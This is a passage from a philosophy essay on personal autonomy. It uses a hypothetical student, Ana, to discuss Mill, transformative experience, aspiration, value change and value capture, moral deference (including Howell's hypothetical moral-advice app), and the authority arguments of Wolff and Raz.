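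Mill defends the third by arguing that people exercise judgement, discriminating feeling and even moral preference only when they make a choice. Someone who follows custom gets no practice "either in discerning or in desiring what is best". Mental and moral powers, like muscles, improve only with use. A person who plans her own life has to observe, reason, foresee and decide, and then be firm enough to keep to her decision. If she lets the people around her plan it, she needs only an ape's ability to imitate.

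The comparison with muscles is plausible, but Mill overstates his case. A person can think hard about a custom and then follow it, and Mill later grants that following custom intelligently is better than following it blindly. He also says that people exercise these abilities in proportion to how much they decide for themselves, so his argument counts more heavily against an adviser who decides everything than against one who decides once. As a doctor, Ana would make hard decisions every day, so her judgement would hardly weaken. But those decisions would give her less practice in working out what she wants, and choosing a career is one of the few times most people have to do that.

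Mill makes two claims for choice and does not always keep them apart. One is that choice produces better results. Mill argues that fitting a man with a life is no easier than fitting him with boots, which must be made to his measure or chosen from a whole warehouse. People also learn from one another's experiments in living, so even those who don't want freedom gain when others use it. This claim depends on the facts, and it fails wherever someone else would choose better. Some of Mill's own facts are wrong, such as his statement that China had stood still for thousands of years because its people had all become alike, which historians today would reject.

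Mill also claims that choosing is part of a good life, whatever its results. He complains that most people see no intrinsic worth in individual spontaneity, and he calls the free development of individuality "one of the leading essentials of well-being". Mill was a utilitarian, who judged actions by the happiness they bring, but his claim is consistent with this because he counted individuality as part of happiness. He admits that someone might be guided along a good path and kept out of harm's way without ever using their own judgement, but he asks what that person would be worth as a human being.

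In On Liberty, John Stuart Mill imagines automatons in human form that could build houses, grow corn, fight battles, try legal cases and even say prayers. He thinks it would be a considerable loss to exchange the people of his day for them, even though he considers those people starved specimens of what human beings could be. He compares human nature to a tree, which has to grow on all sides according to its own inward forces, rather than to a machine built to a model.

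Mill's automaton example gives less support to the value of choosing than it seems to. Nearly everyone would object to replacing people with automatons, but perhaps only because the machines would enjoy nothing. Wall's case of a person who never controlled the life that suits her is a better test of whether choosing matters in itself, and Mill offers little to persuade a reader who sees nothing wrong with that life. His comparison of human nature to a tree is also weak support, because trees don't choose how they grow and fruit trees do better when pruned.

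Still, the adviser is likely to get better results, so Ana has to rely on the claim that choosing is part of a good life. If that claim is true, a career the adviser picked would lack something however well it went, and she and the adviser would have to weigh that loss against its better prospects.

### Choosing what one cannot yet value

Mill says little about how a person could choose for the sake of values she does not have yet. Ana faces such a choice. She likes playing, but a musician's life also includes auditions, teaching bored children, and whatever makes thirty years in the second violins worthwhile despite the pay. She can't yet know what all this would be worth to her.

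L. A. Paul (2019), in *Précis of "Transformative Experience"*, uses vampires to illustrate the problem. Dracula offers someone a single chance to become a vampire. Friends who have accepted are delighted with their new lives, but they explain that only a vampire can understand what is good about being one. Paul calls this a transformative experience because it would teach a person what something is like, which she could not learn any other way, and would change what she cares about most. Tasting durian, an example in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, teaches people what the fruit tastes like and how they value it, but presumably leaves their lives much as they were. Having a child, emigrating or becoming a lawyer can change a person in both ways, according to Paul.

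On the usual account of rational choice, a person estimates what each option would be like, assigns it a value and weighs that value by how likely it is. Someone facing a transformative choice can't do this, because she doesn't know what the new life will be like, and living it may change her preferences. Paul suggests that such choices can still be rational if people make them for the sake of revelation, meaning that they choose whether to discover what the new life is like and who they will become in response to it.

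This makes the adviser's record less impressive. The people who took the adviser's advice were glad by their own standards, but ten years of medicine may have given them those standards, much as becoming a vampire gives people a taste for blood. Comparing them with the people who decided alone is still useful, because those people also had ten years to grow into their choices, and fewer of them were glad. But the comparison measures how satisfied Ana's possible future selves would be, and she might care about something else.

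The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* describes another problem with the record, taken from the philosopher Moss. Suppose half of all women who give birth call it miraculous, but only a tenth of those who decline an epidural do. A woman who may decline one can't say that she has an even chance of a miraculous birth. Ana, too, would need to know that she doesn't belong to some group for which the adviser's figures don't hold, and the trait that would put her there may be one that nobody has noticed. She therefore can't be sure that the adviser is right about her, as we have been assuming.

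Paul's critics think people know more in advance than she allows. Harman argues that someone who helped bring up a much younger sibling has some idea of what being a parent is like, and Kind argues that someone with a good imagination can build on the experience of babysitting to imagine parenthood. Dougherty, Horowitz and Sliwa imagine a mystery box that gives everyone who looks inside a good experience, though nobody can describe it. It seems perfectly rational to look. Paul answers that a person with similar enough experience has already undergone the transformation. She also says that someone who looks into the box because others enjoyed it isn't choosing on the basis of what it will be like for her. That is true, but the choice still seems rational. A summer in an orchestra would give Ana some relevant experience, though it would teach her more about being a musician at twenty than at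 fifty.

Paul's chooser makes a leap and then finds out what it is like, but Agnes Callard (2018), in *The Problem of Self-Creation*, a chapter of her book *Aspiration*, describes people who work towards a value over months or years. One of her examples, which Katsafanas (2019) discusses at length in *Review of Agnes Callard, Aspiration*, concerns two students in a music class. One wants a good grade and wouldn't care if he got it without learning to appreciate music. The other also wants a good grade, but she would refuse any way of getting it that didn't help her to love music for its own sake. She doesn't yet love music in that way, and she can't say to her own satisfaction what she hopes to get from the class. She bribes herself with chocolate to keep listening to a symphony, which someone who already valued music wouldn't need to do.

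Callard calls what this student is doing aspiration. She says the student acts on a proleptic reason, which anticipates a value the student only partly grasps. Such a reason has one side that appeals to the student as she is now, such as the grade, and another that she could fully understand only if she became the person she is trying to be.

Callard uses this idea to answer a puzzle she adapts from Strawson. If Ana's new values follow from her old ones, she has only worked out what she was already committed to. If they don't follow, they just happened to her. Either way, she has not made herself into someone new. Callard replies that the puzzle depends on the earlier self setting the standard, whereas in aspiration the later self sets it. Ana measures her listening against what a lover of music would hear, and knows that she falls short. Ordinary causes can still explain how she changes,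 because the later self only sets the standard for whether she is succeeding and doesn't have to cause the change.

Katsafanas agrees that people do this but sees no need for a special kind of reason. He used to hate running, though he liked being outdoors, clearing his head and having a challenge. As he kept at it, running became easier, he noticed more to enjoy, and he eventually loved it for itself. At every stage he had enough ordinary reasons to continue. The music student also has ordinary reasons, since people she respects love this music and she would like to know why. Katsafanas seems right that such reasons can explain each step, but Callard's account better explains why the student would feel she had failed if she finished the class with top marks and still found symphonies dull.

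On either description, the person has to do the work of coming to value something. Callard grants that parents, teachers and lovers transform people, but says that they typically can't do so unless the person takes part. This is a better answer to the sceptic who proposed that a good adviser could decide first and teach Ana the reasons afterwards. The adviser might be able to teach her facts about salaries and working hours that way, but can't come to love medicine for her. Admittedly, she could do that herself at the medical school the adviser had chosen.

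### Legitimate and illegitimate changes

Values can also change for the worse, as Beth's did when the brainwashers changed them. To distinguish good changes from bad ones, Nora Ammann (2023), in *1. Premise one*, first argues that values do change. A person may replace one value with another, as when she stops eating meat because she has changed her mind about animals. She may add a value, such as compassion, and keep those she had. Or she may refine a value, as when she has understood honesty as not saying false things and later decides that it also forbids misleading people with true ones.

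Ammann mainly argues that nobody is born with a complete picture of the world. People keep meeting situations they have no settled attitude towards, as they did when reliable contraception appeared, and they have to form one. She adds that a genuine change in values could have gone another way. A child who hates violence may grow up to be a pacifist, or to favour a strong state that keeps the peace, and it would be odd to say that both convictions were in the child all along.

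We can't sort good changes from bad just by asking whether the new values are better, because the person will answer differently before and after. Ammann therefore looks at how the change happens. She imagines a man who suspects that he is missing something in jazz and spends weeks listening attentively until he loves it. A woman also comes to love jazz, but only because she has joined a cult that venerates it and uses drugs and psychological pressure on its members. Both end up with the same harmless taste, but the man directed the change and could have slowed, stopped or redirected it at any time. On this view, a legitimate value change comes through a process that the person can understand and take part in. Christman's historical test is similar, but people apply it by looking back on how a desire formed, whereas they can apply Ammann's while the change is still happening.

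Legitimacy comes in degrees. Someone who grows to love jazz because a website kept recommending videos about it has less control over the change than the man at the concerts, but much more than the woman in the cult.

The requirement that people be able to stop is the hardest part of the criterion to defend. Parenthood transforms people's values, and nobody can try it for a month and then withdraw, yet it would be strange to call the change illegitimate. Perhaps it is enough that parents chose to begin, knowing they couldn't turn back, and can still question what sort of parents they are becoming. The criterion would also forbid anyone to press a button that instantly turned the whole world against war, a drawback Ammann accepts.

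By this criterion, many things could legitimately change Ana's values, including the adviser's figures, a summer in an orchestra and ten years working in a hospital. Even if the adviser had enrolled her without asking, she might come to love medicine fairly legitimately, provided she could have left. Her love of medicine would be more suspect if debt had kept her there until she stopped minding.

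### How grades can narrow what a student cares about

People can also lose the room to develop their values without anyone manipulating them. In *Value Capture*, the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen (2024) describes what happens when people adopt an institution's measure of success as their own. A person begins with values that are rich and subtle, or still forming. Her surroundings present her with an explicit version of them, usually simplified and often a number. Then "the simplified version takes over," as Nguyen says in an interview quoted in Daily Nous' *Value Capture in Philosophy* (2026), and it dominates her reasoning without her having adapted it.

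School grades are an example. According to the historians Schneider and Hutt, whom Nguyen cites, early American schools graded in different ways, mainly to encourage learning. Administrators and employers later pushed for a standard system they could read at a glance. In written comments, a teacher can advise a future nurse and a future journalist differently, but nobody can average those comments. With grade averages, an admissions officer can sort a spreadsheet of applicants in seconds.

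Capture explains how people come to internalize a measure. *Value Collapse* (Nguyen, 2022) examines why they might keep it. A fifteen-year-old, Ana, might take biology because she wants to know how living things work.

1. Her school gives her grades. They are clear, everyone understands them, and they soon settle how she spends her evenings, while her curiosity remains vague.
2. People's values direct what they look at and how closely. As Ana now wants good grades, she attends to whatever the examination covers.
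3. Grades draw a sharp boundary around what matters. Curiosity about living things might well have extended to the frogs in the pond behind the school, and she would have had to go and see. But the frogs are not on the syllabus.
4. She therefore misses the experiences that could have shown her what the grades leave out. She never learns that she could happily spend an afternoon watching frogs.
5. Having met nothing that makes the grades look incomplete, she sees no reason to revise her aim. It seems to her that she already knows what a good education is.

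An ambitious student may work for grades for years and still notice that they bore her. If her values have collapsed, she is much less likely to notice.

Nguyen draws on the philosopher Elijah Millgram's account of how people's values should develop. People try out a goal for a while, and their interest or boredom shows them whether it fits. This adds to Mill's argument about boots by explaining how people learn what fits them. When Nguyen took up rock climbing, he adopted the usual goal of climbing ever harder routes and was miserable. He then began looking for elegant routes that he could climb with delicacy and control, and he flourished.

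The evidence for capture is better than the evidence for collapse. The sociologists Espeland and Sauder studied online discussions among people applying to American law schools after a magazine began to rank the schools. Most applicants seemed to care about the rankings themselves, whereas earlier applicants had often been pushed to ask what they wanted from a legal education. Some had a practical reason, because employers care about rankings too. The United Nations' Human Development Index, which ranks countries by quality of life, is a clearer case because no concrete rewards depended on a country's position. Governments became intensely concerned about their positions even though the committee behind the index had published it with long warnings that it was a gross oversimplification. Collapse also depends on the claim about attention, which Nguyen offers as a possibility but does not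 test, and plenty of students do notice that they are bored.

People sometimes want a measure to capture them, as when they buy a step counter to get themselves out of the house. Nguyen admits that this can look like a gain in autonomy, since it helps them overcome weakness of will, and he is undecided whether capture harms autonomy at all. He objects instead that a person has to accept such a measure whole, like a software licence, and can't adjust it to suit her life. Someone who asks after a few months whether counting steps has made her feel any better is using the measure without being captured by it. The same is true of Callard's aspiring student, who uses the grade to keep herself listening.

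### Should people want their deepest values never to change?

There is a serious argument that people should resist changes in their deepest values, however they come about. Ana judges possible futures by what she values most. If she comes to value something else, she will pursue that instead, and things will go worse by her present standards, so she has reason to prevent the change. Ammann notes that expected utility theory, the standard theory of rational choice, treats any real change of values as undesirable or irrational. On this view, what looks like healthy growth is only a change in how people pursue the same values. For example, a man who loses interest in a yellow box when he learns it contains no chocolates still likes chocolate.

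People who aren't decision theorists can feel this too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts Parfit's story of a young Russian socialist who stands to inherit a fortune and fears that he will then lose his ideals. He asks his wife to regard him as having ceased to exist if that happens. Similarly, if Ana heard that surgeons often grow callous, she would want to avoid becoming callous herself, and knowing that she wouldn't mind once it happened would not console her.

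Ammann argues against the idea that only shallow values change while deep ones stay fixed. When Garry comes to love poetry, we can always say that he was after pleasure all along and has found a new source of it. But we could have said the same if he had taken up jazz or given up both, so the supposed deep value doesn't explain why he came to love poetry. Describing values this way also makes them harder to pass on. A friend who can describe what moves her in a poem is more likely to win Garry over than one who recommends poetry as an efficient way to get pleasure. These are good replies to the claim that every change has a fixed value underneath it, but they don't show that it would be a mistake to want one's values fixed.

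A better reason to leave values open is that they may be wrong. Someone who made her values permanent at eighteen would make her errors permanent too, which Kant thought the synod had no right to do to its successors. She can leave her values open without welcoming every change. The young Russian fears that money will corrupt him. He would deserve less sympathy if he feared hearing a good argument against socialism. Ana can guard against callousness and still be willing to discover that music matters less to her than she thought.

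A defender of fixed values could answer that Ana's deepest value must then be finding out what is worth caring about, and that she should want to keep that value. This seems right, but it gives up most of the defender's position, since her other values stay open to revision. Most people would want to protect a few other values too, such as their horror of torture, because they are surer of these than they could be of any process that might change their minds.

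### Religious and traditional lives

People who live by a faith or a tradition may feel that all this favours the restless, and Mill gives them reason to. *On Liberty* presents Calvinism as the theory that self-will is humanity's one great offence and that obedience contains all the good people are capable of. Mill compares those who live by it to trees clipped into the shapes of animals. His one argument on believers' own terms is that a good creator would want people to use the abilities they were given. But he assumes that people who obey have stopped developing.

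People who follow a tradition are often still developing their values. A novice in a convent who says prayers that don't yet mean much to her, hoping that they will, is as clear a case of aspiration as the student with the chocolate. Constant reconsideration also isn't good for everyone. Mill himself says that a way of life that keeps one person's abilities in their best order can be a distracting burden to another, and for some people the burden may be having everything open to question. Defenders of tradition could add that a tradition has been through far more trial and error than one person could manage in a lifetime.

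People can also refuse Paul's invitation to find out who they might become. *Choosing to be changed* objects that choosing for the sake of revelation overlooks a person's moral reasons and her practical identity, roughly the roles and commitments through which she understands herself. A devout woman who is not at all timid might turn down a new life abroad because it would not fit who she takes herself to be, and because her parish relies on her.

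Kant's view is easier than Mill's to reconcile with such lives. He wanted the ruler to protect congregations that reformed themselves but not to hinder those that preferred the old order, and he objected only when nobody could publicly question that order. By that standard, a settled life is reasonable if the person living it could question it and get a fair hearing, even if she seldom does. It is much harder to defend a community that cuts off anyone who leaves, or that never lets its children learn that other people live differently, because its members have no good way to find out whether its values are good.

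## Taking another's word about right and wrong

Children and people who live by a tradition take much of what they believe about right and wrong on trust. Many philosophers find this odd in an adult. If Ana asks a stranger the way to the station and believes him, nobody would think less of her. But suppose a friend tells her that eating meat is wrong, and she believes it just because the friend is usually right about things. If someone asks her what is wrong with it, she can only say that her friend told her so.

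Philosophers use the term "moral deference" for believing that something is right or wrong only because someone else says so. It is puzzling why deferring to a friend who knows what she is talking about should seem worse than asking her for directions. Moral deference bears directly on the third step of the argument, that a decision from someone else gives a person no grasp of its reasons, because someone who defers can have the right answer without knowing why it is right.

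Howell (2012), in *Google Morals, Virtue, and the Asymmetry of Deference*, counts a belief as deferential only if another person's belief sustains it. Someone who asks for advice and then sees the point of it for herself is no longer deferring. Obeying an authority is different too, since people can do as they are told and still think it wrong. No one objects, either, when a person relies on others for the facts behind a moral view. Davia and Palmira, in *Moral Deference and Deference to an Epistemic Peer*, describe a man who has decided for himself to give to whichever charity saves the most lives per dollar, and who asks a friend in the non-profit sector which one that is.

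Howell is slightly more troubled when a person's parents ask whether they brought her up well, and she asks a priest to weigh values that she and the priest share, such as honesty and honouring one's parents. He is most troubled when the priest's answer gives her a new value that she can't connect with any she already held.

### A puzzle for moral realists

Sarah McGrath, in *Skepticism about Moral Expertise as a Puzzle for Moral Realism* (2011), turned this oddity into a problem for moral realism, the view that there are moral facts and that they don't depend on what anyone thinks. Davia and Palmira set out the argument like this:

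1. If moral realism is true, there are moral experts, because some people will be better placed than others to discover the facts.
2. If there are moral experts, it should not seem suspicious to defer to them.
3. It does seem suspicious.

The conclusion of this argument is that moral realism is false. Emotivists, who think that moral judgements express feelings, can easily explain the suspicion of taking another's word about right and wrong. On their view, the friend has only a feeling about meat, not a fact to pass on, and Ana has feelings of her own. McGrath favours one of the realist replies, but her main aim is to show how hard the puzzle is to solve.

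Davia and Palmira think it is also a puzzle for many other people. It threatens any view on which the answer to a moral question doesn't depend on whom you ask, including Korsgaard's Kantian view, which is not realist. Hills (2013), in *Moral Testimony*, adds that if there were no moral truth, the sensible response would be to stop making moral judgements. But people who won't take a friend's word about meat keep making them, and think they ought to make up their own minds.

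The second premise looks the weakest. A pupil who copies her mathematics answers ends up with true beliefs about a subject as objective as any, but her teacher is still disappointed. Realists can accept that moral deference is disappointing if they can say what it leaves out.

### Whom to trust

Perhaps nothing is missing when Ana takes a friend's word about right and wrong, and her only problem is that she can't tell which of her friends to believe. To check someone's record on moral questions, she would already have to know the answers, so she would have no need to ask. Howell replies that she could test an adviser on questions she is sure about and then trust the adviser on others. He also points out that he defers to scientists whose records only a handful of their colleagues could assess.

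Disagreement makes the difficulty worse, because thoughtful people come to opposite conclusions about meat. Sliwa (2012), in *In defense of moral testimony*, compares Ana to someone who has bought a supposed Monet and finds that experts disagree about whether it is genuine. The owner can't settle the matter by believing whichever expert she happens to ask. Disagreement is a good reason not to defer about meat, but it is probably not the whole problem, because deference seems worse where everyone agrees. An adult who believes that torturing babies is wrong only because a friend told him so is more alarming than one who takes a friend's word about meat. Hills also notes that doubts about people's moral reliability apply equally to one's own judgement, so they can't explain why a person should prefer her own.

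Davia and Palmira have a subtler version of this explanation. Many things can make one person a better judge than another, including having more information, being less biased and being sober. If Ana and her friend are equal in all of these, they are peers, and it is strange to drop one's own judgement in favour of a peer's. This explanation fits many friends quite well, but it works less well if some people are simply better at moral judgement, as one chess player can be better than another who sees the same board.

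To remove any doubt about whom to trust, Howell imagines an app, Google Morals, that answers moral questions as Google Maps answers questions about streets. A user wondering whether the pleasure of a steak outweighs the suffering of an animal types in the question and gets the correct answer. Howell thinks something would still be wrong with people who simply deferred to the app, even if they knew it was reliable. Psychologists have since studied how people take moral advice from real machines, whose answers are not guaranteed to be correct.

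### What the app can't pass on

Hills's answer is that they would lack moral understanding. Suppose Ana asks the app whether it would be wrong to choose music, given that she could save lives as a doctor, and it answers that it wouldn't be. Suppose too that the reason is that people may give some weight to their own deepest ambitions, even when they could do more good elsewhere. On Hills's account, Ana understands why the choice is permissible if she grasps that this is the reason and can, in the right circumstances:

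1. follow someone else's explanation of it;
2. explain it in her own words;
3. get from the reason to the conclusion;
4. get from a similar reason to a similar conclusion, for instance about a surgeon who wants to retire at fifty and paint;
5. supply the reason when she has only the conclusion;
6. do the same for the surgeon.

The app's answer gives Ana none of these abilities. She knows she may choose music, but she can't say whether the surgeon may retire, or whether her own answer would change if she were the only person in a remote valley who could train as a doctor. Hills compares moral understanding to practical skills like swimming, which people rarely acquire by being told what to do. If the app explained its answer, Ana might come to understand, but only by learning to use the explanation herself, and then she would no longer be taking the app's word for it.

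Hills gives two reasons why moral understanding matters. People who have it can judge new cases correctly, and they can do the right thing for the right reasons. Acting for the right reasons is what gives an action moral worth. Kant contrasted a shopkeeper who gives correct change out of duty with one who does it out of self-interest. Hills adds a third, who does it because someone told him it was right. He may mean well, but he isn't acting on the reasons that make it right. Howell disagrees. In his example, Sally learns from her priest that lying is wrong and then tells the truth because lying is wrong, while Bobby tells the truth because the priest said so. Howell is right that Sally has a better motive than Bobby, but she may still not know what a lie does to the person who believes it.

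Howell's more serious objection is that someone can have moral understanding and still lack what matters, or lack that understanding and be no worse a person. He imagines Urkel, who has mastered ethical theory but has no moral intuitions. Urkel asks the app for his basic premises, such as whether causing unnecessary pain is bad, and then explains and applies them as well as anyone. Ursula reliably does the right thing and feels as she should, but she can't explain herself and struggles to follow people who can. Urkel does far better on Hills's list, but Howell finds Ursula more admirable, and most readers probably will too. Fileva (2022), in *Moral Testimony and Collective Moral Governance*, makes a related point about trolley problems, in which someone can save several people from a runaway trolley, but only if one other person dies. Most of us judge some versions differently from others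 without being able to say why, and hardly anyone thinks we should stop relying on our intuitions until we can.

Sliwa has since argued, in *Moral Understanding as Knowing Right from Wrong*, that moral understanding is the ability to know right from wrong, and that Hills's account is too narrow to explain why first-hand experience is so important to moral understanding. On Sliwa's view, Ursula presumably has a great deal of moral understanding.

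### Character and authenticity

Howell thinks the problem with deference lies in the person's character. To be generous, someone must be reliably disposed to give, feel good about giving and believe that she should, and these must fit together. A belief taken from an app comes without the disposition and the feeling. Howell compares this to learning from a knowledgeable friend that Verdi's *Aida* is a great opera, which someone can believe without wanting to hear it. Similarly, someone might learn from the app that she should give much of her money to the poor, and hand it over with a burning sense of loss. She would have done nothing wrong, but she wouldn't be generous. And if she had to ask whether suffering was bad, her character was already lacking something before she deferred.

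Hills accepts that full virtue requires this kind of integration but doubts that deference is especially bad for it. People can "just see" that they ought to help the needy without caring much, and an intuition can be as disconnected from a person's other beliefs as anything an app told her. A true belief taken on trust might even be the first step towards a better character. *What's Wrong with Moral Deference?* makes much the same point about moral education, in which children learn what is right well before they understand why.

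Mogensen (2015), in *Moral testimony pessimism and the uncertain value of authenticity*, rejects the earlier accounts and traces the unease to an ideal of authenticity, or being true to oneself, which makes special demands on moral beliefs. Ana's beliefs about what she owes other people are a large part of who she is, unlike her belief about where the station is. If she holds those moral beliefs only because a friend told her they were true, it is hard to say that she is living by her own values. This would explain why deference can seem odd outside morality too. Davia and Palmira suggest that deference becomes more suspicious the more central a subject is to someone's sense of identity, which is why people mind it more in religion and politics than in geography.

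Fileva objects that moral considerations easily override authenticity. If systematic deference would make people do right more often, she doesn't see how wanting to be authentic could be a good enough reason to refuse. I think both views can be right, because an attachment to authenticity might explain why people feel uneasy about deferring without showing that they ought to act on the feeling.

Fileva's own explanation is that societies like hers treat the search for moral truth as everyone's job. They leave physics to physicists, but they expect each adult to consult their own moral compass and speak up when something seems wrong. More traditional and religious societies divide the work differently, and people there may see nothing odd in deferring to an elder or a holy book. Fileva prefers the first arrangement, partly because a trusted authority may be selfish or mistaken, and partly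 because deference can damage a person's dignity. She cites the butler in Kazuo Ishiguro's *The Remains of the Day*, who concludes, "I can't even say I made my own mistakes," after giving his working life to a misguided lord.

### The case for deferring

None of these explanations shows that Ana should refuse to defer, and Enoch argues in *Moral Deference* that she is sometimes morally required to do it. He starts from the claim that people must minimise the risk of acting wrongly, other things being equal. If Ana knows that a colleague is a better judge of some question, she runs a greater risk by following her own judgement than the colleague's. So, other things being equal, she must defer.

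Suppose that on yes-or-no moral questions of a certain kind, Ana is right 70% of the time and her colleague 90%, and that their mistakes are unrelated. Out of every hundred questions, they will disagree on 34, and the colleague will be right on 27 of those. In these disagreements, Ana will act wrongly 27 times if she follows her own judgment and 7 times if she defers. The people she wrongs by not deferring could fairly complain that she was practising her moral reasoning on them. Knutzen, in *Deference and Ideals of Practical Agency*, doesn't share Enoch's general enthusiasm for deference, but agrees that refusing to defer can be reckless.

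*Moral Reasons for Moral Beliefs* (Reisner and Van Weelden, 2015) describes a choice between relying on a moral expert and reasoning for oneself. Gillian is shipwrecked on an island at war and meets an inhabitant who may or may not mean her harm. She can be fairly sure of escaping only if she shoots him with a harpoon gun. Before leaving the ship, she could have picked up either a device that displays a moral expert's beliefs or a pill that would speed up her own reasoning, so that she quickly reached the conclusion she would have reached with plenty of time. The expert is more likely to be right. With the pill, Gillian would do her own thinking, but the islander would bear the extra risk of her being wrong, and it is hard to see how she could justify that to him.

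Sliwa defends deference with much more ordinary examples. A couple wonder whether it is fair to ask the richer set of parents to pay more towards their wedding. A schoolgirl can't tell whether her friends are teasing a new classmate or bullying her. They each ask a friend whose judgement they trust and follow the advice, and nobody would object. Sliwa thinks they have good reasons for this. The couple stand to gain from one of the answers, and the schoolgirl is inclined to excuse her friends. If they reconsidered the advice, they might only talk themselves out of it. Other people may also have had more practice. Sliwa compares recognising unfairness to reading X-rays, which people learn by looking at many of them.

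Sliwa argues that when deference looks bad, other features of the case are to blame. In one case, a man sees a child drowning and phones a friend to ask whether he should ruin his new suit to save her. His ignorance is appalling, but given that ignorance, phoning is the best thing he could do. In other cases, the person asking for moral advice really wants someone to blame if things go wrong.

Fileva replies that if the answer to a moral question is obvious, something is wrong with a person who has to ask, and if it is controversial, Sliwa herself says that testimony is unreliable, so it isn't clear when deference is acceptable. The wedding and bullying cases seem to fall in between, since neither question is obvious or widely disputed. But the couple already care about fairness and the schoolgirl already thinks bullying is wrong, so these cases show that it is fine to rely on others in applying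 one's values. They give less support to adopting a new value because someone recommends it, although Sliwa doubts that anyone can draw a sharp line between the two.

### A question on the ward

Suppose Ana did become a doctor and is working her first month of nights. A man who has been in a car crash asks her whether his wife is alive. His wife died an hour ago, and he is going into surgery in ten minutes. Ana thinks she should say she doesn't know. A nurse who has faced this question for thirty years tells Ana that he must hear the truth now, but she has no time to explain why. Assume the nurse is a much better judge of such things. Ana also suspects she favours the lie because she dreads the conversation. She still can't see that the nurse is right, but she believes her and tells him the truth.

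Ana was right to defer. She had no time to think, she had good reason to trust the nurse over herself, and the man would have suffered for her mistake. Lee, Robson and Sinclair explore a more cautious view in *Moral Testimony as Higher-Order Evidence*, on which other people's testimony can give someone reason to revise a moral judgement but never to form one. That view would have let Ana doubt her plan to lie, but the man was waiting for an answer, and she could not have worked out what to say from doubt alone.

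Still, Ana lacks the nurse's understanding of why she should tell the man the truth. When his brother demands to know why she couldn't have waited until after the operation, she can't explain. A week later, a woman with dementia asks where her husband is. He died six years ago, and Ana doesn't know whether the nurse's answer applies here too. She may also have told the man the truth as if reading it from a card, because she didn't yet see what he gained from hearing it.

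Ana can make up most of this loss. Knutzen argues that it is generally worse to keep holding a moral belief on someone's word than to acquire it that way. If Ana asks the nurse to explain after the shift and thinks over the answer, how she came by the belief will hardly matter. It would be disappointing if she were still telling patients the truth in twenty years only because a nurse once told her to, unlike if she had held a belief about the mating habits of arctic foxes on the same basis for that long.

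So the loss gives Ana a reason to go back and ask, but it didn't give her a good enough reason to ignore the nurse. *Testimony and Moral Understanding* (2013) argues more generally that the value of understanding doesn't show that people should refuse to rely on moral testimony, even while they are still inquiring. In *Moral testimony pessimism*, Crisp (2014) defends the view that moral deference is regrettable, but only in the sense that there is a reason against it, which other considerations may outweigh. Reisner and Van Weelden call a claim this weak plausible but rather uninteresting. It is more interesting than they allow, because it explains why Ana still has to go back and ask after rightly relying on the nurse.

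How much weight the reason has depends largely on who would be harmed by a mistake. Ana can work out for herself whether she may skip a distant cousin's wedding, even if a friend would be slightly more likely to get it right, because the cousin won't suffer much if she is wrong. On the ward, she shouldn't accept even a modest extra risk to a patient for the sake of her own moral development.

But other people also have an interest in Ana's understanding. There won't always be a nurse to ask, and her later patients will be safer if she has learned to judge for herself. Google Morals would weaken this reason, since she could carry it with her, but she would still need to notice if it went wrong. Sliwa gives the example of a trusted doctor who recommends a spoonful of cyanide for a headache. A patient can tell that this is bad advice only because she already knows something about cyanide. If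 Ana had always taken her moral views from the app, and its advice was to do something monstrous to a patient, she might have no way to tell that the advice was wrong.

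## When another may decide: authority and paternalism

Ana took the nurse's advice because she thought the nurse knew better, and she was free to ignore it. But if the senior surgeon orders Ana to leave a patient and come to the operating theatre, the surgeon expects her to come whether or not she agrees. The adviser who sends in Ana's medical school forms doesn't even give her the chance to refuse. Someone who knows better is worth listening to, but it is less clear that knowing better entitles them to give orders or to act in another person's place.

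### Wolff's case against obeying anyone

Wolff (1970), in *The Conflict Between Authority and Autonomy*, denies that an autonomous person can ever accept a command as a reason to act. He defines authority as the right to command and be obeyed, and distinguishes it from power, the ability to make people comply by force or threats. A thief with a gun has power over his victim but no right to the wallet. A government that sends a tax bill claims a right to the money, which is why people talk about cheating the government but not cheating a thief.

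Obeying, for Wolff, means doing what someone says because that person says it. If the surgeon convinces Ana that the patient in theatre is in greater danger, and she goes for that reason, she has accepted an argument and hasn't obeyed anyone. His own argument then runs roughly like this:

1. People who can choose and reason have an obligation to take responsibility for their actions, which includes trying to work out what they ought to do.
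2. Taking responsibility means making the final decision oneself.
3. Someone who obeys a command leaves the final decision to whoever gave it.
4. So a person who meets this obligation never obeys, and no state has a right to obedience.

Wolff thinks an autonomous person can learn about her obligations from others only by following their reasoning, as a mathematician follows a proof she hadn't thought of. She can't just take their word for it, as people must with an explorer's reports of distant places. By this standard Ana failed on the ward, because she told her patient the truth without seeing why she should.

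People can still have good reasons to do what they are told. On a sinking ship, a passenger may obey the captain because confusion would get people killed. She would do the same if everyone were following another passenger's instructions, so she isn't treating the captain as an authority. Similarly, an anarchist of Wolff's kind obeys the law at home for the reasons a tourist obeys it abroad, without accepting that the state has authority over her.

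Wolff's example of a doctor weakens his case against obeying governments. He says that a patient who commits himself to whatever treatment the doctor prescribes gives up his autonomy about his health, and that this is reasonable. He even wonders whether, in a world of technical experts, it is ever reasonable not to. But if it can be reasonable to give up some autonomy to a doctor, the obligation to keep it has exceptions, and Wolff would need to show that the reasons for obeying a government could never be as good. He is more convincing when he says that people who obey remain responsible for what they do. If the surgeon ordered Ana to falsify a patient's record, the order wouldn't excuse her.

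### Authority as a service

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz gave the best-known answer to Wolff. In *The Problem of Authority*, he takes the central problem to be whether anything could justify subjecting one's will to another's. He thinks something can, because an authority may help people do what they already have reason to do. He called this the service conception of authority, which has three theses. *Darwall Versus Raz on Practical Authority* (McBride, 2011) quotes the main formulations. Suppose a committee of specialists at Ana's hospital has written rules for how much of a dangerous drug to give.

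1. According to the dependence thesis, an authority should base its directives on reasons that already apply to the people it directs. Ana already has reason to give each patient a dose that suits his weight and kidneys, and the committee should go by the same facts.
2. According to the normal justification thesis, the normal way to show that someone has authority over a person is to show that she will probably comply better with those reasons by accepting the directives as binding than by trying to follow the reasons directly. Ana will give the right dose more often if she keeps to the rules than if she works out each dose herself.
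3. According to the pre-emption thesis, a directive replaces some of her reasons and doesn't just add another. The committee has already allowed for the patient's weight. If Ana looked up the dose and then reduced it because the patient was thin, she would be counting his weight twice.

On this account, Ana still governs herself, because she uses her own judgement to decide that the committee's doses will be better than hers. Gur (2024), in *The Razian Response to Philosophical Anarchism*, replies that the conflict with autonomy remains even if Raz is right, since one aspect of a person's autonomy gives way to another. Ana uses her judgement to decide whom to follow, but gives up using it to decide the dose.

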